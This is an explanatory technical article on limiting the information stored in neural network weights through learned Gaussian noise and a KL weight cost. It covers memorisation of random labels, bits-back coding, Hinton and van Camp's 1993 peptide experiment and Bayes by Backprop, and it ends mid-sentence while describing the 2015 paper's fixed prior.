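# Penalising the information in a neural network's weights with learned Gaussian noise

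## Memorisation, and how information in weights is counted

Penalising the information in a neural network's weights trains the network to store less about the particular examples in its training data. The weights are the adjustable numbers in the chain of simple operations that turns an input into an output. Ordinary training gives each weight a single value. Under this method, training instead learns the centre and width of a narrow bell curve of values for each weight, and the training objective includes a penalty that grows as these curves differ more from one the designer fixed beforehand. Hinton and van Camp proposed this penalty in 1993 in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*, arguing that a network generalises well when its weights hold much less information than the outputs it has to learn.

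Image classification is the usual test bed. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 small photographs for training and 10,000 held back for testing, each in one of ten classes such as frogs or trucks. For each photograph, the network gives a probability to every class. Its loss on that photograph is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave the correct class. The loss is zero if that probability is 1, and ln 10 ≈ 2.30 if all ten classes get equal probability. The training loss is the sum of these losses over the training photographs, and training reduces it by changing the weights in many small steps. Test error is the share of held-back photographs that the network gets wrong. The generalisation gap is the difference between the error on the training data and the error on new data. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, place this gap at the centre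 of statistical learning theory, the branch of mathematics that studies when success on a sample carries over to new cases.

### Perfect training accuracy with nothing to learn

A low training loss is a poor guide to the size of the gap. The best-known demonstration is *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016), which replaced every training label in CIFAR-10 with a randomly chosen class, so that no image gave any clue to the label of another. It then trained several standard networks with the same settings used for the true labels. All four networks below reached 100% training accuracy with the true labels and almost exactly the same accuracy with the random ones.

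| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (small version) | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet (small version) | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

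Guessing gives 10% test accuracy, so the networks in the last column had learned nothing useful. Changing only the labels raised Inception's generalisation gap from about 14 percentage points to about 90. Training on random labels took longer by no more than a small constant factor. The networks also fitted images made of pure noise. On ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels and 0.11% test accuracy.

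The usual regularisation methods did not reliably prevent this. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, stopped AlexNet from fitting random labels on CIFAR-10, but Inception and the fully connected networks still fitted them perfectly with it. On ImageNet, a network trained with both weight decay and dropout (which switches off random units during training) still reached 91.18% training accuracy on random labels.

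The result is a problem for the classical theory, which bounds the gap through the capacity of a whole class of models, roughly the number of different labellings the class can fit. If a class can fit any labelling, the bound is too loose to be useful. Zhang and colleagues also proved that even a two-layer network with only 2n + d weights can fit any labelling of n examples that have d input numbers each. For their version of CIFAR-10, that is 102,352 weights, about a sixteenth as many as Inception has.

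A popular response is to credit good generalisation to the simplicity of the particular network that training finds. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that, for properties such as small weights or a short description, no theorem connects the simplicity of a single model to its test error, so people now appeal to simplicity where they once had a proof. Low information in the weights is open to the same suspicion, but it has more theoretical support than most such properties. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) points out that several families of proven bounds on test error involve the amount of information that the weights hold about the training data.

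Memorisation means storing in the weights facts about particular training examples that do not help to predict new ones. Fitting random labels is the pure case. *On Information Captured by Neural Networks* (Harutyunyan, 2023) lists several looser senses, from fitting wrong labels to reproducing long passages of training text word for word. Some storage of individual examples is useful. When Harutyunyan removed the examples that networks had stored most individually, test accuracy fell substantially. The definition excludes such useful storage, even though one cannot distinguish it from harmful storage by the training score.

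Memorisation and generalisation are hard to separate on real data. A language model that correctly gives 2 to the power of 100 may have stored the answer or may have learned to multiply. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measure memorisation by counting how many more bits the trained model saves in encoding an example than a reference model of the general data source would save. Random data avoid the problem because they contain nothing general to learn, so all the bits the model saves come from memorisation.

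### Counting what the weights hold

A label picked uniformly at random from ten classes holds ln 10 = 2.30 nats of information, or 3.32 bits. (A nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.) The 50,000 random labels that Inception fitted therefore hold about 115,000 nats, which is 166,000 bits or 21 kilobytes. These labels are independent of the photographs, so a network that gets every label right must store this information in its weights.

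The count also works for partly learned labels. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, score each label by the number of bits that the network's prediction saves over a uniform guess. With ten classes, a network that gives the correct random label a probability of one half has stored 3.32 − 1 = 2.32 bits of it.

Harutyunyan calculates in the other direction, from stored information to training errors. Suppose each label in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, is changed with probability 0.8 to a wrong digit chosen at random. If the weights hold no information about the labels beyond what the images reveal, the network must on average get at least 80% of its training labels wrong. Storing one bit of such information per example lowers that minimum to 40.5%.

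The number of weights is a simpler but poor measure of the information they hold. At the common 32 bits per weight, Inception's 1,649,402 weights take up 6.6 megabytes, over 300 times the size of the random labels. The network that learned the true labels takes up the same 6.6 megabytes, although it could exploit regularities and did not need to memorise 50,000 independent labels. Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, call the number of weights "merely an upper bound on the complexity" of a network.

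Morris and colleagues trained models built like GPT (the transformer design behind most language models) on random sequences and found that they store at most about 3.6 bits per weight. Doubling the precision of each weight from 16 to 32 bits raised their average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so nearly all of the extra bits went unused. Other estimates are lower and depend on the set-up. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) cites work by Allen-Zhu and Li on invented biographies that gave 2 bits per weight when the model saw each fact 1,000 times and 1 bit when it saw each fact 100 times. Experiments in *Local Redundancy* (2026) gave 1.0 bits per weight for an image model and 1.7 for a time-series model, and Song and Ye measured about 0.785 in small transformers.

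Even an exact figure for capacity would only be an upper limit on what a model memorises. Song and Ye trained their transformers on division modulo a prime number, using half of all possible problems and testing on the rest. For the prime 113, that half is 6,328 problems, whose answers would hold about 43,000 bits if they were random. In these experiments, models with capacity well above such a count still learned the general rule straight away, without first memorising the answers.

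How precisely a weight has to be set is a good guide to how much information it holds. *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?* (Achille, Paolini and Soatto, 2019) starts from the case where disturbing a weight does not change the loss. That weight holds no information about the task, and it could be rounded or randomised without affecting the loss. If a tiny disturbance raises the loss, the weight holds a lot of information. Deliberately adding noise to a weight limits the information it can hold, because a weight known only roughly can carry few bits.

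### The learned distribution and its charge

The noise is Gaussian, meaning it follows a bell curve fully determined by its mean μ and its width (or standard deviation) σ. With mean 0.5 and width 0.1, about 95% of draws fall between 0.3 and 0.7.

The prior, p, is the distribution over the weights that the designer chooses before seeing any data, for example mean 0 and width 1 for every weight. Training produces the learned weight distribution, q. One weight might end at mean 0.5 and width 0.1, while another that is not needed for the task stays at mean 0 and width 1. Many papers call q the variational posterior, a name from Bayesian statistics. Achille and colleagues caution against interpreting either distribution as a Bayesian belief, since both are choices of code when measuring information.

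The KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far q departs from p. It is the average, over weights drawn from q, of the logarithm of the ratio between the two:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\mathbb{E}_{w\sim q}\left[\ln\frac{q(w)}{p(w)}\right]$$

It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. For a single Gaussian weight and a prior with mean 0 and width 1, it works out as

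$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\ln\frac{1}{\sigma}+\frac{\sigma^2+\mu^2}{2}-\frac{1}{2}$$

The weight at mean 0.5 and width 0.1 therefore contains 1.93 nats of information, and the unused weight contains none. Narrowing the first weight tenfold, to 0.01, raises its information to 4.23 nats. The extra 2.30 nats correspond to one more decimal digit of precision and match the information in one random ten-class label. A weight with no noise would contain infinite information, because a number with unlimited digits could in principle encode the whole training set. If the noise is independent across weights, their information adds up, and the sum over the network is called the weight cost. Hinton and van Camp derived it as the length of the message needed to send the noisy weights to someone who already has the prior.

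Mutual information measures how much one random quantity reveals about another. Between the trained weights w and the training set D it is

$$I(w;D)=\mathbb{E}_{D}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(q(w\,|\,D)\,\|\,q(w)\big)\right]$$

where q(w) is the average of the learned distributions over all the training sets that might have turned up. Suppose the data consist of one fair coin toss, and training puts a weight at +1 for heads and −1 for tails, with a width of 0.1. The two cases are impossible to confuse, so the weight holds one bit about the data, or 0.69 nats. Its weight cost under the prior with mean 0 and width 1 is 2.31 nats. The cost overshoots because the prior is a poor match for where the weight actually ends up. This always goes the same way: as Achille and Soatto show, the weight cost averaged over training sets is an upper bound on the mutual information, whatever prior the designer fixed.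 "Information in the weights" means the mutual information, and the weight cost is the computable stand-in for it. Harutyunyan, Reing and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Generalization by Controlling Label-Noise Information in Neural Network Weights*, use a narrower version that counts only what the weights reveal about the labels once the inputs are known, which is the quantity behind the MNIST figures above.

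The training objective puts the pieces together. Training looks for the q that makes the following total as small as possible:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{w\sim q}\Big[-\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(y_i\,|\,x_i,w)\Big]}_{\text{data cost}}\;+\;\beta\,\underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)}_{\text{weight cost}}$$

The formula is the data cost plus β times the weight cost. The data cost is the loss summed over all N training examples, where x is an input and y its label, averaged over weights drawn from q. The penalty weight, β, sets how much the weight cost counts relative to the data cost. At β = 0 the weight cost drops out, and nothing limits how closely the network fits the training data. At β = 1 the formula is the standard objective of variational inference, a general technique for approximating Bayesian calculations, and a one-nat reduction in the data cost exactly offsets a one-nat increase in the weight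 cost. Memorising a random label reduces the data cost by at most 2.30 nats compared with an even guess, and storing the label takes at least as much information, which is why Achille and Soatto expected networks to stop fitting random labels near β = 1.

According to Achille and colleagues, the weight cost can rule out wholesale memorisation of the labels only when it is well below the information in the labels, and in ordinary deep networks it is far above that. If every weight in the Inception network contributed 1.93 nats, as in the example, the total would be about 3.2 million nats, against 115,000 for all the CIFAR-10 training labels. Achille and colleagues therefore attach little meaning to the total at any single setting of β and look at how it changes as β varies.

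## What a noisy weight costs to store

The weight cost measures the length of a message. Hinton and van Camp imagined a sender who has the inputs and correct outputs of a training set, and a receiver who has only the inputs. The sender wants to give the receiver every correct output using as few bits as possible. The sender can send the outputs directly, or fit a network whose layout both sides know in advance, then send its weights and its error on each training case. In the second method, the receiver runs the network on each input and adds the error to get the correct output.

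Sending the network shortens the total message only if the weights take up fewer bits than they save on the errors. Under the minimum description length principle, which goes back to Jorma Rissanen in 1978, the best model of some data is the one that makes the total message shortest. A network that memorises random labels doesn't shorten the message, because its weights must contain every bit saved on the errors. Precise weights also take many bits to store. At 32 bits each, those of the small Inception network take up over 300 times as many bits as the CIFAR-10 labels they predict.

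Shannon's coding theorem gives the length of the second part of the message. If the sender and receiver have agreed on a probability for every value, an ideal code uses −ln(probability) nats for the value that occurs. A label to which the network gave a probability of one half takes 0.69 nats, or one bit. For a classifier, the length of the coded labels therefore equals the usual training loss, as Blier and Ollivier (2018) point out in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*.

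Hinton and van Camp worked with numerical outputs. A real number has endless digits, so they rounded each error to a fine tolerance t and took its probability from a bell curve centred on zero. An error e then costs

$$-\ln t+\tfrac12\ln 2\pi+\ln\sigma_e+\frac{e^2}{2\sigma_e^2}$$

where σₑ is the width of the bell curve. With that width fixed, only the last term depends on the network, so the shortest message comes from the smallest sum of squared errors.

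### Weight decay as a crude code

The sender can code the weights in the same way, rounding each one to a tolerance t and taking its probability from a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and standard deviation s. If t and s are the same for all weights, the only part of the code length that training can change is the sum of w²/(2s²). Adding that sum to the squared errors gives weight decay. Hinton and van Camp read the success of weight decay as support for a "crude" form of the description length principle.

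Weight decay is a crude measure of a weight's message length because it ignores precision. With a prior of width 1, a weight of 0.5 takes 7.95 nats to send if rounded to the nearest thousandth and 14.86 nats if rounded to the nearest millionth. The weight decay term is 0.125 nats in both cases. Nearly all of the message consists of digits that weight decay leaves out, and Hinton and van Camp called it "a terrible waste of bits" to send them all when a network may work just as well with rough values for many of its weights. Graves noted in *Practical Variational Inference for Neural Networks* (2011) that with exact weights the omitted constant is usually so large that the network cannot compress the data at all.

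A penalty that leaves out precision can also miss information stored in a weight's digits, as Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*. In principle, one small weight could hold an entire text while its weight decay penalty stayed close to zero. They tried a penalty that counts the bits in the numerator and denominator of each weight written as a fraction. Under this penalty, 0.1 is penalised less than the smaller number 0.02234, because 0.1 is 1/10 and 0.02234 is 1117/50,000.

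The test started from small recurrent networks that already solved a formal-language task perfectly, and an evolutionary search kept changing them under different penalties. On strings of well-matched parentheses, the test loss stayed within 0.1% of the best possible value with the fraction-counting penalty, but rose to 10.7% above it with a penalty on squared weights. When the search could change the weights but not the structure, the loss with the squared-weight penalty ended just 1.2% above the best value. Much of the increase in the first test therefore came from extra units and connections rather than from over-precise weights.

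The length of a weight written as a fraction jumps as the weight changes, so Abudy and colleagues could not train with their penalty by gradient descent. Hinton and van Camp had noted the same problem with any scheme that rounds weights to a fixed set of values, because the cost has no smooth derivative. The width of a Gaussian varies smoothly, which is the practical reason for measuring precision with noise.

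### Bits-back coding, step by step

Hinton and van Camp showed that a noisy weight takes fewer bits to send than a precise one, even though the sender seems to need to send a width as well as a mean. They named their argument "bits back", but Honkela and Valpola (2004), in *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding*, credit the idea to a 1990 scheme by Chris Wallace.

The argument also needs a supply of random bits that the receiver wants anyway. Another file that has already been compressed will do, since well-compressed data look random. Suppose training has given a weight the distribution q with mean 0.5 and width 0.1, the prior p has mean 0 and width 1, and the tolerance is 0.001. The exchange then works as follows.

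1. The sender uses some of the random bits to pick one precise value from q, say 0.537. On average the choice uses up 6.024 nats' worth of random bits.
2. The sender sends 0.537 in the code based on p. On average this takes 7.957 nats.
3. After doing this for every weight, the sender sends the errors that the network makes with the values drawn. Their average length is the data cost.
4. The receiver decodes the weights, runs the network and adds the errors. The receiver now has the full training set.
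5. The receiver runs the same learning algorithm on the same data and arrives at the same q.
6. Knowing both q and the value 0.537, the receiver works out which random bits led to that choice. Those 6.024 nats of the other file have arrived at no extra charge.

The true price of the weight is the difference, 7.957 − 6.024 = 1.933 nats. The tolerance has no effect on it. With a tolerance of one millionth, the sender sends 6.908 nats more and the receiver recovers 6.908 nats more. For any q and p, the average of what the sender sends minus what the receiver gets back is

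$$\mathbb{E}_{w\sim q}\big[-\ln t-\ln p(w)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{w\sim q}\big[-\ln t-\ln q(w)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{w\sim q}\left[\ln\frac{q(w)}{p(w)}\right]=\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$$

Adding this over the weights gives the weight cost, and adding the errors gives the training objective at β = 1.

A computer can turn random bits into a weight and then recover the bits from the weight. Flamich (2025), in *Data Compression with Relative Entropy Coding*, explains this through ordinary lossless compression. A good compressor designed for q turns values drawn from q into strings that look like random bits. Decompressing a string of random bits therefore produces a value drawn from q, and compressing that value returns the original string.

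*Getting Free Bits Back from Rotational Symmetries in LLMs* (He, Flamich and Hernández-Lobato, 2024) applies bits-back coding to the storage of language models. After pruning with a method called SliceGPT, a model's weights can be rotated in certain ways without changing any output. The storage program uses bits it has already written to choose a rotation, saves the rotated weights, and recovers those bits on loading. This cut the storage of pruned OPT and Llama-2 models by 3–5%. The free choice here is a rotation rather than Gaussian noise, and the program recovers it by matrix algebra, without retraining. Bits-back coding also needs an initial stock of bits, which is wasteful for a short message. The paper uses the model's large embedding layer as that stock.

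The retraining step in the 1993 version works only if the receiver gets the training labels, which someone who downloads a model does not want. *Minimal Random Code Learning* (Havasi, Peharz and Hernández-Lobato, 2018) achieves nearly the same code length without sending any labels. The sender and receiver use a shared random number generator to draw the same list of e^KL values from the prior. The sender picks an entry with probability proportional to q(w)/p(w) and sends only its position in the list. For the weight above, the list has about seven entries, so the position takes 1.95 nats to send. The chosen entry is only approximately a draw from q, but Havasi and colleagues prove that the bias is small when the list is slightly longer than e^KL.

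The length of the list grows exponentially with the KL divergence. At 100 nats it would need more than 10⁴³ entries, so nobody can code a whole network in one step this way. Still, the scheme shows that the weights can be sent on their own in a message about as long as the KL divergence. This is also close to the minimum length. Prahladh Harsha and colleagues proved in 2010 that the average message cannot be shorter than the mutual information between the data and the weights, and that with shared randomness it only has to be longer by a logarithmic amount.

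### The price of one Gaussian weight

For a prior with mean 0 and any width s, the formula given earlier for a width of 1 becomes

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\ln\frac{s}{\sigma}+\frac{\sigma^2+\mu^2}{2s^2}-\frac12$$

The first term grows as the weight is stored more precisely. The second grows as μ moves away from zero or the noise becomes wide compared with the prior. With μ held fixed, the total is lowest at σ = s. If the prior has a nonzero mean m, (μ − m)² replaces μ².

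| Mean μ | Width σ | ln(s/σ) | (σ² + μ²)/(2s²) | Price in nats (s = 1) | Curvature h that justifies this width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.13 | 1.93 | 99 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 3 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The sender transmits a precise value even for the weight in the last row, whose net code length is zero. Sending it to a tolerance of 0.001 takes 8.33 nats, all of which the receiver recovers.

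Wide noise is cheap in the weights but makes the errors longer. In the 1993 paper the expected squared error of an output is the squared error of its average value plus its variance, and noise in the weights adds to the variance. The last column of the table shows where the two effects balance. Let h be the curvature of the data cost at μ, meaning how sharply the cost bends upward as the weight moves away. Noise of width σ then adds about hσ²/2 to the data cost. The derivatives that Graves gives for the two costs cancel when

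$$\sigma^2=\frac{1}{h+1/s^2}$$

If the errors do not depend on a weight, then h = 0 and the best noise width for that weight is the width of the prior. The data cost is a sum over training examples, so h usually grows with the size of the training set, which justifies storing the weights to more digits.

Adding up the description lengths of individual weights gives the correct total only if their noise is independent (the mean-field assumption). If the noise is correlated, the sum overstates the information. Hinton and van Camp expected this overestimate to push training towards solutions with independent noise, but had not yet checked. Honkela and Valpola showed that, in general, the whole message is longer than the shortest possible one by the KL divergence from q to the exact Bayesian posterior, the distribution that Bayes' rule gives for the weights after seeing the data. The message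 length is therefore an upper bound on the ideal length, and Blier and Ollivier later found this bound to be loose for deep networks.

### A prior fitted to the weights

The argument assumes that the sender and receiver both know the prior beforehand. If they guess its width badly, every weight takes many bits to send. Hinton and van Camp therefore let training adjust the prior together with q, and acknowledged that a prior that depends on the data is unusual. Strictly, the sender must then send the prior's settings too, but they did not count those bits. Graves warned that this is safe only while the prior has few parameters compared with the amount of data, because a prior with many parameters could itself store facts about the training set, and the link between compression and generalisation would no longer hold.

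They also replaced the single Gaussian with a mixture of several. Suppose half the weights in a network sit near 0 and half near 1, each with a learned width of 0.1. The best single Gaussian for them has mean 0.5 and width 0.51, and storing each weight then takes 1.63 nats. A mixture of two Gaussians of width 0.1, one at 0 and one at 1, reduces this to ln 2 = 0.69 nats, the information needed to specify which group a weight belongs to.

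The exact KL divergence from a Gaussian to a mixture has no closed form, so the 1993 method used an upper bound:

$$-\ln\sum_i \pi_i\,e^{-G_i}$$

Here πᵢ is the share of the i-th Gaussian in the mixture, and Gᵢ is the KL divergence from q to that Gaussian. The bound is the expected net length of a bits-back code. The sender chooses a Gaussian at random, with probability proportional to πᵢe^(−Gᵢ), tells the receiver which one it is, and uses it to code a weight sampled from q. The receiver later recovers the random bits used to choose the Gaussian and sample the weight.

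### The peptide experiment

Hinton and van Camp tested the method on one task, predicting how effective a peptide (a short chain of amino acids) is from 128 numbers that describe it. They trained on only 105 molecules and tested on the other 420, reasoning that limiting the information in the weights should help most when data are scarce. The network had four hidden units and one output, with 521 weights including biases.

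For a network with one hidden layer and a linear output, the expected squared error can be calculated without drawing random weights. The total input to each hidden unit is Gaussian, and a precomputed 300-by-300 table gives the mean and variance of the unit's output. This method does not work for deeper networks, and the widths of the noise on their weights could not be trained until methods based on random draws were developed.

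The prior was a mixture of five Gaussians, whose means started evenly spaced between −0.24 and +0.24. Training adjusted the mean, width and share of each Gaussian along with the means and widths of all 521 weights. Hinton and van Camp trained the network five times from different random starting points and reported the run with the lowest total cost. In that run, the weights formed three fairly sharp clusters, and the prior changed shape to match them.

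The performance measure is relative error, which is the squared error on the test molecules divided by the squared error from always guessing the average. A value of 1 means the network does no better than that guess.

| Model | How they set the penalty | Relative error on test data |
|---|---|---|
| Four hidden units, noisy weights | Weight cost, with β rising to 1 | 0.286 |
| Four hidden units, weight decay | Chosen on held-out training cases | 0.317 |
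| Four hidden units, weight decay raised gradually | Chosen on the test data | 0.291 |
| Four hidden units, exact weights | No penalty | 0.967 |
| Linear regression, squared-weight penalty | Chosen on the test data | 0.291 |
| Linear regression | No penalty | 35.6 |

Without a penalty, the network was hardly better than guessing. Penalising the information in the weights brought the relative error down to 0.286, about a tenth below the fair result for weight decay. Two of the other models reached 0.291, but only because Hinton and van Camp used the test data to choose their penalties, which they called cheating.

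The advantage over weight decay is small. It comes from one run out of five on a single data set, and the paper gives no figure for how much the results varied between runs. A linear model with a well-chosen penalty did almost as well, so the hidden units added little. The clearest practical gain was that the strength of the weight cost could be set without held-out data, whereas weight decay needed many trials on part of an already tiny training set. Hinton and van Camp called the results preliminary and said the method might need further refinement to become competitive.

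### The cheapest network had learned nothing

The description length argument sets β to 1, but training with β = 1 from the start failed. The optimiser quickly made all the weights equal and negative, and used the output unit's bias to predict the training average for every molecule. Early in training, the easiest way to shorten the message is to remove information from the weights, and the optimiser rarely escaped that solution.

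Hinton and van Camp avoided the trap by starting at β = 0.05 and raising it in twelve stages to 1. Each stage before the last had 100 optimisation steps, and the last ran until the total objective stopped changing. While β is small, the penalty on information is weak, so the weights can learn useful structure. The later stages remove information that doesn't reduce the error enough to offset the full penalty.

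This fixed the training but not the objective. Of all the solutions Hinton and van Camp found, the useless network with equal weights and a relative error of about 1.0 had the lowest total cost at β = 1. The network they reported had a relative error of 0.286 but a longer description. They called this a "serious embarrassment", either for the description length principle or for their way of describing weights.

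A rough calculation shows why the useless network was so hard to beat. In the 1993 formula, the code length of the errors is, up to a constant, N/2 times the logarithm of the mean squared error, where N is the number of training cases. If the good network fitted its 105 training molecules as well as it fitted the test molecules, it shortened this code by 52.5 × ln(1/0.286) ≈ 66 nats, or 0.13 nats for each of its 521 weights. Encoding a weight with mean 0.5 and width 0.5 under a unit prior takes more than three times as many nats. The equal weights of the useless network take almost none, because a fitted prior can centre one Gaussian on their common value with the same width as q.

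Trippe and Turner (2018), in *Overpruning in Variational Bayesian Neural Networks*, studied a milder form of the problem. They trained a network with 50 hidden units on a small set of Boston house prices, with β = 1 and a fixed Gaussian prior. Training switched off 39 units. Each had an outgoing weight held close to zero, while its incoming weights had returned to the prior, where they added nothing to the penalty. As the total loss fell, predictions first improved and then got worse, even on the training data.

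To test whether the optimiser was responsible, they generated data from a network with known weights and started training at exactly those weights, with very little noise. Training still switched off many units, though fewer when there were more data. This suggests that the cause is the objective with independent noise, not a bad starting point. A hidden unit usually has many incoming weights and few outgoing ones. In the peptide network, for example, pinning one outgoing weight at zero would remove the penalty on 129 incoming weights. The lower penalty can outweigh the worse fit, especially when there are few data.

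The network whose weights take the fewest bits to store can also be the one that solves the task. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, used a similar objective, with an adaptive mixture prior, to train transformers to tell whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. They also built a solution by hand, compiling a short program into transformer weights. Those weights took about 870 bits, and the network made no errors on the training data and was 100% accurate on strings of lengths it had not seen. The transformer trained from random weights took 2.8 million bits and was 60.4% accurate on the new lengths, against 56.4% for a transformer trained with no penalty.

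Here the good network had a much lower total description length, but the optimiser could not find it. In a smaller test on a two-layer network, Shaw and colleagues traced part of the failure to the fitted prior. The hand-built solution used a mixture with several narrow peaks, so repeated weight values took few bits to store. During training from random weights, the mixture collapsed into a single broad peak.

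## Learning the noise by backpropagation

The exact calculation that Hinton and van Camp used in 1993 does not work for deeper networks. Graves noted in 2011 that few people had used the method in the eighteen years since, and attributed this to the difficulty of the calculation. He instead sampled a set of weights from q, ran the network with them, and used the resulting loss to estimate the data cost. This works for most neural networks.

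Training also needs gradients, the rates at which the objective changes as each trained number changes. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm, finds the gradient of the loss for every weight in one backward pass through the network. For the mean of a noisy weight, the ordinary gradient at the drawn weights is correct on average. For the width, the exact gradient contains second derivatives, which take a lot of computation, so Graves used the squares of the first derivatives instead. This estimate is biased unless the network models the data perfectly, and averaging more draws doesn't remove the bias.

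The method still worked when Graves trained a recurrent network with 139,536 weights to transcribe recorded speech into phonemes. The error rate was 27.1% with ordinary training, 25.4% with noise of one fixed width on every weight, and 23.8% with learned widths and a fitted Gaussian prior. Encoding the training transcriptions with the network, including the bits for the weights, took 0.286 times as many bits as a code that treats all 39 phonemes as equally likely. That code is easy to beat because some phonemes are much more common than others, but it had been hard to shorten the message at all with the 1993 peptide network.

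### Bayes by Backprop

In *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (2015), Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues removed the bias with an algorithm they called Bayes by Backprop. For each weight, it stores a mean μ and a number ρ that sets the standard deviation, σ = ln(1 + exp ρ). This keeps σ positive for any ρ. For example, ρ = −2.25 gives σ = 0.10.

1. For every weight, draw a random number ε from a Gaussian with mean 0 and width 1.
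2. Set the weight to w = μ + ln(1 + exp ρ) × ε.
3. Run the network with these weights and compute f = ln q(w) − ln p(w) − ln p(data | w), a one-draw estimate of the whole objective at β = 1.
4. Run ordinary backpropagation to get ∂f/∂w for every weight.
5. Compute the gradients for μ and ρ from the formulas below.
6. Move μ and ρ a small step against their gradients.

$$\Delta_\mu=\frac{\partial f}{\partial w}+\frac{\partial f}{\partial \mu},\qquad \Delta_\rho=\frac{\partial f}{\partial w}\cdot\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\exp(-\rho)}+\frac{\partial f}{\partial \rho}$$

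Both gradients contain the same ∂f/∂w, so one backward pass is enough for both. The factor 1/(1 + exp(−ρ)) is the rate at which σ changes with ρ. The terms ∂f/∂μ and ∂f/∂ρ appear because ln q(w) depends on μ and ρ directly as well as through w.

Step 2 is what makes the gradient unbiased. The data cost is an average over weights drawn from q, and q itself changes whenever μ or σ changes, so one cannot simply average the ordinary gradients and expect the right answer for σ. Writing w as μ + σε turns the same quantity into an average over ε, whose distribution never changes. The derivative can then move inside the average, where the chain rule applies:

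$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\mu}\,\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\big[L(\mu+\sigma\varepsilon)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\big[L'(\mu+\sigma\varepsilon)\big],\qquad \frac{\partial}{\partial\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\big[L(\mu+\sigma\varepsilon)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\big[L'(\mu+\sigma\varepsilon)\,\varepsilon\big]$$

Here L is the loss as a function of one weight, and L′ is its derivative, which backpropagation computes. Each right-hand side is an average over ε, so a single draw of ε gives an unbiased estimate of it.

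Suppose the loss is a parabola with curvature 99 and its lowest point at μ, and σ = 0.1. The average loss is 99σ²/2, so the true gradient for σ is 99σ = 9.9. A single draw of the noise ε gives an estimate of 9.9ε², which is 1.4 when ε = 0.37 and 39.6 when ε = 2. The estimates average to 9.9 because the average of ε² is 1, but any one of them can be far off.

The algorithm also estimates the weight cost from the drawn weights, as ln q(w) − ln p(w). Blundell and colleagues found that this estimate performed no better or worse than the exact formula where one exists, but it also works for priors without such a formula.

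### One weight cost for the whole training set

Networks train on minibatches, small random groups of perhaps 100 examples, and update the weights after each one. A full pass through the training set is an epoch. In the coding argument, the sender transmits the weights once, however many examples there are. With M minibatches, each one should therefore carry only 1/M of the weight cost, as Graves pointed out:

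$$\text{cost of minibatch } i=\mathbb{E}_{w\sim q}\big[-\ln p(\text{minibatch } i\,|\,w)\big]+\frac{\beta}{M}\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$$

Summing this over the M minibatches gives the full objective. The shares can be unequal as long as they add up to 1. Blundell and colleagues got good results by giving the first minibatch of an epoch half of the weight cost, the next a quarter, and so on, so that the prior dominates the first few updates and the data dominate the rest.

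A recurrent network applies the same weights at every step of a sequence, but the penalty on those weights counts only once. Fortunato, Blundell and Vinyals (2017), in *Bayesian Recurrent Neural Networks*, cut long sequences into C pieces to make training practical, and divided the penalty by the number of minibatches times C.

Most software reports the average loss per example, while the formula above uses the sum over the minibatch. Averaging divides the data cost by the number of examples in the minibatch, so the weight cost must be divided by the same number. People often forget this and end up with a different β from the one they intended. The table shows the resulting β for 50,000 training examples in 500 minibatches of 100.

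| Loss on each minibatch | Weight cost added to it | Actual β |
|---|---|---|
| Sum over 100 examples | KL / 500 | 1 |
| Average over 100 examples | KL / 50,000 | 1 |
| Average over 100 examples | KL / 500 | 100 |
| Average over 100 examples | KL | 50,000 |
| Sum over 100 examples | KL / 50,000 | 0.01 |

The documentation of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, warns users to scale the penalty so that it applies "just once per epoch". A participant in *MNIST concerns*, a thread on the forum of the statistical programming library Pyro, recalled that a popular tutorial had got this scaling wrong. Because of this mistake, a network that underfits badly at a nominal β = 1 may have trained at β = 100 or more.

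### Why the prior stays fixed

Hinton and van Camp adjusted their prior during training, and Graves reset it to its best-fitting values after every update. Blundell and colleagues got worse results when they adjusted the prior during training, so they fixed it beforehand and chose its settings on held-out data. Their explanation is that the prior has only a few numbers to adjust while the weights have millions, so the prior quickly fits the poor weights from the start of training, and the weight cost then keeps the weights close to those values.

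If the starting weights are all near zero and the prior narrows to a width of 0.1, moving the mean of one weight to 0.5 adds 12.5 nats to its penalty, compared with 0.125 nats under a prior of width 1. Graves saw such a collapse in networks with exact weights. The fitted Gaussian prior narrowed to a width of about 0.055, and the phoneme error rate rose to 35.1%, compared with 27.4% with a fixed prior. Fitting the prior is therefore risky, but it can work, as the best network in that paper used a fitted prior with noisy weights.

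The fixed prior in the 2015 paper is a mixture of two Gaussians, both with mean zero:

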